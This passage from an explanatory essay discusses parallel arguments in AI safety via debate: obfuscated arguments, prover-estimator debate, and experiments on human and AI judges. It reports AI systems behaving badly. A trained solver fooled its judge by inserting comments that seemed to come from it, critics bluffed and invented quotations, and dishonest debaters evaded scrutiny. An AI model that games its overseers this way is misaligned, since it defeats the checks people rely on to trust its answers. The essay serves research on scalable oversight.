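A parallel argument would fit easily into a debate, where each side already has a reason to look for faults in the other's case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check on their own. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, training rewards each system for exposing the other's errors. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate.

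Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each raises the point that most weakens the other's case, so the debate follows one line of argument out of the many they could have had. If both argue well, the outcome is evidence of how the other lines would have ended. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a beginner who cannot judge a professional's move can still see who wins the game.

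The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true, but they describe a case where it should be. Suppose Alice says there are 30 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks how many are below 50 and how many are above it. Her two answers must add up to 30, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after about seven rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

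By similar reasoning, a judge who can make only quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, wins the argument about primes because he can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted.

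### When the judge does not know the words

Irving and colleagues wondered whether a judge could follow a debate about a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without knowing what its terms mean. They hoped that the debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough to check. A parallel argument could help the judge check that inference. Suppose a debater says that every free functor is a left adjoint and F is a left adjoint, so F is a free functor. The opponent replies that, by the same reasoning, every dog is an animal and every cat is an animal, so every cat is a dog. The judge can then reject the inference without learning what a functor is.

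Debaters normally attack a step in an argument by breaking it into smaller steps about the same subject, but a parallel argument can attack it in one short statement about a different subject. The judge then only has to see that the change of subject makes no difference to the inference, and does not have to trust either debater about the original subject, such as functors.

### A flaw that nobody can find

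In 2019 researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and judges had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. At first dishonest debaters often evaded scrutiny by ignoring questions, steering the discussion away from their weak points, or claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

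Stricter rules dealt with much of this, but Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, then reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often give an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which neither debater can locate the faulty step. The honest debater may have excellent reasons for thinking the answer false, but those reasons may come from experience or from concepts that the judge lacks, and they may not help in checking a long argument that uses different reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise concludes that the opponent can only guess where the mistake is.

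One debater makes a complicated argument and says that a mistake is unlikely enough for the judge to trust it. The other says that there is probably a mistake somewhere. The exchange looks the same to the judge whether the dishonest debater is the one making the argument or the one criticizing it. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If one of a thousand steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Checking works much better on robust arguments, which fail only if many steps are false. If 200 of the thousand steps had to be false for the argument to fail, checking 20 steps of a failed argument would find at least one false step about 99 percent of the time.

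The honest arguments about physics were not robust either. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of them, and each already had about 30 steps, many of them essential. To side with the honest debater on a final step, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. A judge has to be able to tell 99 percent from 96 percent to know whether to believe the conclusion. If 30 essential steps each have an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74 percent. At 96 percent each, it falls to 29 percent.

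### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says it does, because a test shows that the number is not prime. Such tests do not need to find a factor. For example, if an odd number *N* is prime, then 2<sup>*N* − 1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. But 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

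The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater can only answer that one of these premises must be false, because the primality test is reliable. The dishonest debater then makes the same argument about the proof that the test is reliable, saying that one of its steps must be false but that it is impossible to say which.

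In this simplest form, a mathematician could say which premise is false. When a number is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other is above it. So if X is below the square root, there is a prime factor above X, and if X is above the square root, there is a prime factor below X. The false premise becomes hard to identify when the dishonest debater divides the range below the square root into, say, ten intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Anyone who could always tell which one could find the factor by repeatedly dividing the interval that contains it, and RSA encryption relies on such factors being hard to find.

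The honest debater could reply with a parallel argument about a smaller number.

| | RSA-2048 | 8,051 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | It has no prime factor below X. | It has no prime factor below 50. |
| Premise | It has no prime factor above X. | It has no prime factor above 50. |
| Conclusion | So it has no prime factors. | So it has no prime factors. |
| Support | Nobody has shown which premise is false. | Before anyone does the division, nobody has shown which premise is false. |

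But 8,051 is 83 × 97. The argument is valid, so a premise must be false, and it is the claim that there is no factor above 50. The parallel therefore shows that "nobody has shown which premise is false" is poor support for the dishonest debater's premises, since the same was true of the premises about 8,051 until someone did the arithmetic, but it does not show that the debater reasons invalidly from them.

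The dishonest debater could object that 8,051 is easy to factor. Dividing it by each prime in turn reaches the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt, whereas nobody has found a factor of RSA-2048 this way. This difference is real, but it helps the honest debater. Failing to find a factor is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one, which is true for 8,051 but not for RSA-2048.

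The parallel does not show which claim about RSA-2048 is false. In the argument about 8,051, the false premise is the one about larger factors when X is 50, but the one about smaller factors when X is 100. The parallel also does not show that RSA-2048 has a factor, so the honest debater still needs the test for that.

The dishonest debater can also use the parallel against the honest one, because "nobody has shown which step is false" is equally poor support for the honest proof. The honest debater must add that the proof is much easier to check than the claims about factors, so someone would probably have found a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might well accept this, and they don't think the prime-factor example would be a real problem for debate. They are more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every step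 and no obvious feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments.

### Bad patterns and false facts

When the ice cube with the bubble melts, the water level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. Here are two invented arguments that the level falls, each with a parallel.

| Argument about the ice cube | Parallel | Is the parallel's conclusion false? |
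|---|---|---|
| When the cube melts, the ice shrinks and the air escapes. What is left takes up less room, so the water level falls. | When a passenger on a boat folds up a deckchair, the boat's load takes up less room, so the water level falls. | Yes |
| A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. The air makes up a tenth of the cube's weight, and it escapes when the ice melts. So the water level falls. | A floating toy boat pushes aside its own weight in water. A pebble makes up a tenth of the boat's weight, and someone takes it out and keeps it. So the water level falls. | No |

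The deckchair example exposes a bad inference from how much room a floating object takes up to how much water it pushes aside. A defender might object that the deckchair was never in the water. The critic can answer that part of the ice cube is above the water too, and that the original argument relied only on how much room the cube takes up.

The toy boat doesn't expose the mistake, because the reasoning about weight is good, and a parallel can reveal a bad pattern of reasoning but not a false fact. The false fact here is that the air makes up a tenth of the cube's weight. Air is roughly 800 times lighter than water, and a critic who knows this should just say so.

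An obfuscated argument may contain either kind of mistake. Even if it contains a bad pattern, the honest debater has to know which step to copy before building a parallel, but nobody knows which step is faulty. Building a parallel for every step would take at least as long as checking every step.

### Whether the judge can share an expert's suspicion

The honest debater could instead attack the argument as a whole. A reader commenting on *Debate update* suggested starting a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work, because the debater must be able to explain to the judge why the argument is suspicious. A physicist who has solved many problems may have a reliable feeling that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them clean, but a layperson can't check that feeling.

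A parallel might convey part of the reason. The honest debater could show the judge another long physics argument, let the judge look for a mistake and find none, and then reveal that an experiment has shown its conclusion to be false. The judge would learn not to trust a long argument just because they can't find a flaw in it. But honest arguments can be just as long, so a judge who learned only this would wrongly distrust them too. To avoid that, the judge would have to see that the suspicious argument is more like the bad example than a good one, which may require a physicist's expertise.

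Another commenter suggested that each debater write out a full argument in terms the judge understands, so that the opponent can quote any passage and demand support for it. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

### Setting the opponent a problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, describes something close to a parallel argument for the dispute about factors. The honest debater multiplies two new primes, which it keeps secret. It then gives the product to a copy of the opponent that has not seen the debate and asks whether the number has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy answers no and one of the primes is in that interval, the honest debater can show the prime to the judge. This shows that the opponent makes claims it can't support, which is a reason to doubt its similar claims about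 RSA-2048.

A commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". An opponent that happened to know the factors of the original number could say this truthfully about the new one. The reply was that the honest debater would need assurance that the two problems are about equally hard, so that ignorance about one is evidence of ignorance about the other. Nobody had found a useful way to state that assumption precisely. It resembles the equal support condition, but applies to what a debater can find out instead of to premises.

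The new number must also look like the original, or the copy could recognise it as a trap. For some problems, nobody can make a suitable example. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a number, called a hash, from which it is practically impossible to recover the text. If the problem is to find a text whose hash begins with many zeros, making a solved example is as hard as solving the problem. But if the problem may ask for any hash, the honest debater can choose a text first, calculate its hash and ask the opponent for a text that produces it.

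### Unfair parallels and cross-examination

A dishonest debater can use parallels too. Against the argument that whales breathe air because they are mammals, it could offer the parallel that sharks breathe air because they are mammals. The honest debater would have to explain that nothing supports the premise that sharks are mammals. This takes longer than offering the parallel, but it narrows the debate to a claim the judge can check.

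According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Irving and colleagues' original rules made judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. This would not reliably deter unfair parallels, because a debater can build one from true statements. A debater can truthfully say that the shark argument has the same form as the whale argument and that its conclusion is false, and mislead only by suggesting that this refutes the whale argument. Barnes and Christiano saw the same trick in their experiments, and they added a question to each round about whether the debater's claims, taken together, support the answer. For parallels, the rules could require the critic to state which step the two arguments share and why their premises have equal support. The honest debater would then have a specific false statement to attack.

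Critics can also be vague about which step the two arguments share. A dishonest critic may use one reading of that step to show that the arguments match and another to show that the conclusion is absurd. Suppose the honest debater says that a bridge will hold tomorrow because engineers loaded it with twice tomorrow's traffic and it held. The opponent replies that, by the same reasoning, a car that has passed its inspection will never break down. If the shared step is "it passed a test, so it will never fail", the conclusion about the car is absurd, but the honest debater never reasoned that way. If the shared step is "it passed a harder test, so it will pass an easier one", the fair parallel is that a car that has towed two trailers can tow one, which is sensible.

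Cross-examination makes this harder. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a particular statement. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate, and copies cannot communicate with each other. The honest debater could ask several copies which step the bridge and the car have in common, and show the judge any contradictory answers. The critic can avoid contradictions by settling on one reading in advance, but then the honest debater can attack that reading. This method suits AI systems because a computer can save copies of them. In experiments with people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in place of a copy.

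In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems believed to be larger, though again only for debaters with unlimited computing power. It exposes a debater who hides what it knows or changes its story, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because if the dishonest debater doesn't know which step is false, its copies don't know either.

### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

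In a raffle with a thousand tickets and one prize, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it does not follow that no ticket will win. Likewise, a judge who is almost certain of each of a thousand steps in an argument cannot infer that all of them are true. An honest debater can use this parallel when a dishonest one treats a few successful checks as proof that the whole argument is correct. But the honest debater still needs separate evidence of a mistake, because a raffle must have a winner but an argument may have no mistake.

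*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which a debater can win by expressing this kind of doubt. The prover, Alice, argues for an answer, while the estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
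3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims to examine further.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a human can judge.

In each round, Alice also says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She gains points if she is right about the direction of his error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of that error. Before the last round, the error is the difference between his earlier estimate and what his new ones imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his estimate and the human's verdict.

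A debater can hold off an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Suppose Alice splits the range below the square root of RSA-2048 into ten intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one does, but not which, so he gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If a human could judge whichever interval Alice picked, and she said Bob's estimate was too low, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She would do no better by saying it was too high. Bob's estimates are also consistent with his belief that RSA-2048 has a factor, because he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false without saying which.

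Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Let *d* be the number of times Alice breaks down a claim, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive her argument is to errors in the smaller claims. The last round is worth at most 1 point.

- If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she can expect at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d* + 1</sup> points on nearly every question, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice answers a fraction *s* of questions correctly, Bob can hold her average to at most *s*/*ρ*<sup>*d* + 1</sup> + *η*, where *η* is an error that he can shrink by doing more computation.

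Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, as long as *η* is small enough. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the amount is manageable if she makes only a few smaller claims at a time.

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable argument, meaning one with a small *ρ*. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. Her claim fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so a one-in-four chance of error in each could, at worst, overturn it every time. That makes *ρ* 4, and if *d* is 3, Alice can expect at least 1/256 of a point. But if an argument needs all ten of its steps to be true, a one-in-ten chance of error in each could overturn it every time. Then *ρ* is 10 and the guarantee falls to 1/10,000 of a point.

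Long chains of essential steps are therefore the worst case, and such arguments caused trouble in the physics debates. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the method, Barnes wrote that the stability condition rules out these arguments and that the method does not solve the original examples. A July 2026 version of the paper changes the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem. The new definition does not strictly exclude these arguments, but the method saves computation only if *ρ* is much smaller than the number of claims in each round.

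When there is no stable argument for the truth, the method rejects a correct answer rather than risk accepting a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist if there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but they do not know how often that happens in practice. An honest Alice must also know the answers to the smaller claims she makes. Irving explained in the comments that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If she knew which interval contained the factor and he did not, she could avoid that interval and collect points for his unnecessary doubts about the others.

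### What debaters learn in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made a first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 percent. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what training can teach. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and their debates were short, so the models may have been too weak. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

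The difference between what debate rewards and what a system can learn from it also matters for larger models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, because most of the theory concerns which answers a debate can certify.

Training a larger model on a simpler kind of debate has worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its answers eventually got worse. With a critic trained to argue that the solution was wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the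 critic. (Other experiments in 2026 tested the judges instead: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports what its title says, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat one-sided advice only if the judge was capable enough.)

The critics learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often bluffed and made up quotations. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but critics trained with it ended up behaving like the others, because they were rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. If critics were trained to use parallels, telling them to use only fair ones would probably fail in the same way unless unfair ones went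 unrewarded.

Two of Kenton and colleagues' rule changes could matter for parallels. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote at length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Heidelberger's point about water fits within that limit, but a careful explanation of why a parallel's premises have equal support may not. The researchers also tried letting the solver reply to the critic. This made no difference with the standard judge but helped the weakened one, even though the solver's replies were often loud and accusatory. An honest debater facing an unfair parallel would need such a reply to point out how the two arguments differ.

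## Whether judges and readers are moved for the right reason

A reader who gives up Podhoretz's argument after hearing Heidelberger's reply may have noticed that something can come before heroin use without leading to it. Another reader may only have laughed, and may not want to agree with someone who now looks foolish. Both reject the argument, but the second would also reject a good argument if a critic made it look silly. No published experiment seems to distinguish between these two reactions. Several come close because they used something like a parallel argument or recorded what persuaded the judges of a debate.

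### Argument and insult

Communication researchers call a close relative of the parallel argument a "rebuttal analogy". According to Whaley's *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, such an analogy both answers an opponent's claim, by comparing it to a familiar case, and attacks the opponent's competence or character. Whaley suspects that people use it mainly for the attack, since they could argue in more respected ways.

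In one of Whaley's examples, from 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz had raised the possibility of arranging a quick vote on military aid in case a ceasefire in Nicaragua broke down. Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, said that this was like discussing the terms of a divorce during the wedding. The parallel argument would be that a marriage may also break down, so the couple should settle now what happens if it does. But many couples do that in a prenuptial agreement, and few people find it absurd. The comparison is funny because the couple are discussing divorce during the ceremony. Wright may have been objecting to the timing, because openly preparing for more fighting would endanger the ceasefire, but the joke is no evidence that it would have.

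Another example is less fair. The sociologist Henry Steadman said that the public misjudges the insanity defence because of a few outrageous cases, which make up a very small portion of the total. The psychiatrist Abraham Halpern replied that this was like saying that leaks from nuclear plants are not very serious because they don't happen often. In the exchange Whaley quotes, Steadman said that the outrageous cases were untypical, not that they were harmless. Halpern refuted an argument Steadman did not make, but a listener thinking about nuclear leaks could easily miss the difference.

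Two experiments tested how rebuttal analogies affect readers. In each, people read one of four messages, either with a rebuttal analogy or with the same argument made without one. *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998) reports that readers judged communicators who used the analogy less ethical and less competent. Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, found that readers also liked these communicators less. The analogies affected what readers thought about and remembered, but Whaley and Wagner found no significant difference in attitudes.

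These results suggest that a critic who uses a parallel may lose some goodwill without persuading anyone. Parallels may still persuade slightly, because an experiment can miss a small effect. The results also don't show why readers disapproved. Some may have disliked the insult, and others may have noticed that a comparison was unfair, as Halpern's was. To find out, the researchers would have had to sort the analogies into fair and unfair ones and write polite and rude versions of each.

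Ridicule seems to matter less when someone is correcting a false claim. In an experiment with 610 people, *Do the right thing* found that corrections on social media reduced misperceptions whether their tone was rude, affirming or neutral. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (2022) tested 849 people and found satirical and ordinary fact-checks equally good at lowering agreement with false information about crime rates. So a critic with a fair parallel probably doesn't need to make it funny. But the corrections in both experiments were right, so neither can show whether mockery would turn people against a true claim.

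### Correcting a bad argument

*Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (Vraga, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a correction that contained a parallel argument. The target argument was that carbon dioxide is plant food, so emitting it is good. John Cook, one of the researchers, describes the two corrections in Cranky Uncle's *Which counters misinformation better*. The factual correction explained that plants also need a comfortable temperature and a steady supply of water. The other explained that the argument oversimplifies what plants need, and illustrated the fallacy with a cartoon about eating ice cream. A parallel on that theme might be that ice cream contains calcium and bones need calcium, so the more ice cream we eat, the better. Both arguments infer that more of something is good because it supplies one thing we want, without considering its other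 effects.

The researchers divided people from a national sample into five groups. One group saw only the myth, and the others saw one of the two corrections either before or after it. The factual correction reduced belief in the myth only when it came after the myth. The correction that explained the fallacy worked in either position, apparently in part because it made the post containing the myth seem less credible. But people found this correction less credible than the factual one, which fits the finding that rebuttal analogies make a speaker look worse.

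This study comes closest to directly testing whether a parallel argument changes minds, but people who saw the ice cream cartoon also read an explanation of the fallacy, and the explanation alone may have produced the effect. Testing the explanation and the cartoon on separate groups would have settled this. Vraga and colleagues also measured belief in the myth, which combines an argument with its conclusion. Someone who fully understood the correction would conclude only that the argument fails, and might still think emissions are good for some other reason. The correction would appear to work better on someone who merely found the myth ridiculous, because that person would probably reject the conclusion too.

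The effect may also depend on the topic. In *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (2019), people saw misinformation about climate change, gun control or the HPV vaccine, followed by a correction that either explained the faulty logic or used humour. Both kinds of correction reduced misperceptions only about the vaccine. When a reader doubted the Instagram result, Cook called it "just one study" and said researchers should test other issues and fallacies.

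People who learned to find such faults themselves would not need a correction for every myth. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor called LFTutor to teach this skill. It uses a language model to argue with a student who thinks a fallacious passage is logical. At each turn, it identifies the flaw in the student's latest reply, then either explains the flaw, asks for evidence, questions an assumption or refutes the student's argument. The refutations follow methods from Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin's textbook, which also discusses the bumper stickers about guns.

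Twenty people each argued with LFTutor and with an ordinary chatbot about passages from US presidential debates. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated LFTutor's helpfulness 4.15 and the chatbot's 3.35. The experiment did not measure whether people became better at spotting fallacies, and it did not separate parallel arguments from other kinds of refutation.

In 1,000 conversations with simulated students, LFTutor held its position 88 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the chatbot. Shi and colleagues count giving in as a failure, which is reasonable when the passage is fallacious, but a tutor that never conceded anything would get a perfect score. To detect such a tutor, the researchers would need students who defend a good argument that the tutor has wrongly called a fallacy.

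### What moves the judge of a debate

A judge in a debate hears both sides, so the opponent can point out an unfair comparison or a bad inference. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can still sway the judge. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for long or technical answers or a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

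Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 percent would have chosen that side. Training a system to win such debates would therefore reward the rhetoric, whether or not the system's answers were true.

Faulty reasoning is the most relevant kind of rhetoric here, because a parallel argument is supposed to expose it. Its estimated effect was 7.1 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment doesn't establish that fallacies helped. The researchers had assigned only about 80 people to those debates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, they would have needed nearly five times as many, about the number who took part in the whole experiment.

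Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. This kept the comparison clean, but it meant that nobody pointed out the new fallacies. They also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of rhetoric that was selected for swaying a judge and went unanswered. A follow-up could have the opponent answer a fallacy with a parallel argument in one version of the debate and with a plain explanation in another, then compare how much of the shift remained.

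Some evidence suggests that exposing the fault would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side that had used biased rhetoric chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But they identified the biased side after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then found it easier to call that side biased.

Of the judges who explained their verdicts in writing, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the figures compare two stories with two others that may have been harder. The result about physical evidence could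 have the same problem, since some stories may have contained more of it.

A better sign of understanding is whether people can apply what they learned to a new question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people, including a test of this kind. The debates were about little-known facts in science and technology. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about US policy toward them in the 1970s. Some people then answered the question the debaters had discussed, and others answered a related one, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

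| What people read | Question afterwards | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | The one debated | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate between two AI systems | A related one | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A conversation with one AI adviser | The one discussed | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. That group also started below 50 percent, so it had more room to improve than the others. The second row is the most relevant to parallel arguments, because a reader who has understood one should recognise the same fault in another subject. The change in that row was in the right direction but too uncertain to show that any learning carried over to other subjects.

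The last row doesn't show how much influence the adviser had. The adviser argued for the true answer in half the conversations and the false one in the other half, so someone who always believed it would be right 50 percent of the time, which is close to the result. The adviser may have persuaded almost everyone or almost no one. Experimenters testing parallels would have the same problem if half their parallels were fair and half misleading, and they reported only the average number of correct verdicts.

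AI judges did not benefit as consistently. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Discussion among a panel of similar AI judges did not solve the problem. A minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a wrong minority adopted it, even if the judges who were right had been more confident. This pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Several copies of one judge might therefore persuade each other to accept a parallel that one of them had recognized as unfair.

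### Checking a critic or trusting one

A judge who is moved for the right reason checks whether the critic's example works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined how often AI judges did this. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after reading only the first model's defence.

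The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, with equal weight on both kinds and a maximum of 100. It also shows how often the judge had worked something out for itself in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Improvement with a critic | Verdicts checked without a critic | Verdicts checked with a critic |
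|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped the first three judges, who kept checking when it joined. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B improved by only 7.3 points, but the improvement was still significant. The last two judges checked less often with the critic, as if its opinion had made checking unnecessary, and they did not improve.

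Elasky and colleagues describe one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, so that a certain total matched the requested value. For a tree with three points, the total cannot be less than 5. The program rejected only requests for totals below 3, so it wrongly accepted a request for exactly 3. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that a total of 3 was impossible, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced what the program would do, and rejected the program.

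In the other case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that appeared to check this, but the table included a special case for 0 that was not in the program. The judge confidently dismissed the criticism. Someone who looked only at the form of the verdict would think the judge had been careful.

A judge could fail in the same way with a parallel argument, by writing that the premises have equal support without considering what supports them. This would be harder to detect, because nobody can settle the question by running a program. One sign would be if the judge wrote only "both premises are well supported", which could be said of any pair of arguments, and didn't mention specific evidence, such as "nearly every heroin addict drank water first, and nobody disputes it".

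Checking may not have made the difference. The critics paired with the last two judges were also no better than those judges at recognising a correct answer, so even a careful judge might have learned little from them. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the two explanations.

The critics in this study were free to agree with the answer and were not told to mislead the judge. When they helped, it was mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and they hardly increased its rejections of correct ones. Their opening statement was enough, since removing the later speeches changed at most 6 percent of the verdicts for the three judges that improved. A fair parallel argument would suit a single opening statement, but the other side would still need a chance to reply to an unfair one.

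People can trust an AI system too readily even when they have time to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first estimated which answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research.

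The experiment measured both how far GPT-4's answers moved people and whether the answers were correct. People moved further toward correct answers, so they had some ability to tell them from wrong ones. But doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. At the end they were right about 74 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done about as well by copying its answers without doing any research.

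Several participants said they concluded that GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. A parallel argument shows the flaw: "I read a whole cookbook and found nothing that says the bridge is unsafe, so the bridge is safe." As in the dispute about RSA-2048, finding nothing counts as evidence only if the search would probably have found an error if there was one. Legal questions are hard for people with no training, so many of these searches would probably have missed an error.

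Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research, but the list did not make them more accurate. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Parallels written by the system being tested could have the same weakness. A model that fails to detect the fault in its own argument may copy a harmless step into the parallel and leave out the faulty one.

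Showing people both sides did not work much better in a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people each answered only four questions using the older model GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people who could chat with it and 73 percent for those who also read a short argument for each answer. The arguments may have kept people from doing worse than the model, but they didn't help people outperform it.

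### A misleading parallel against a good argument

None of these experiments had a critic use a misleading parallel against a good argument, which would best separate the effect of understanding from that of ridicule. The crutches and shoelaces parallels to the diet soda argument show why this test matters, as does the car inspection parallel to the argument that a bridge will hold because it has held a heavier load.

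| Target | Parallel | A reader who follows the reasoning | A reader who reacts to the absurdity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet soda (faulty) | Crutches (fair) | Trusts the target less | Trusts the target less |
| Diet soda (faulty) | Shoelaces (misleading) | Does not change | Trusts the target less |
| Bridge (good) | Car inspection (misleading) | Does not change | Trusts the target less |

The two readers behave alike in the first row, and the ice cream experiment tested only that kind of case. The second row shows how someone could reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The third row is the most important for overseeing AI systems, because a critic who can win there can persuade a judge to reject the truth.

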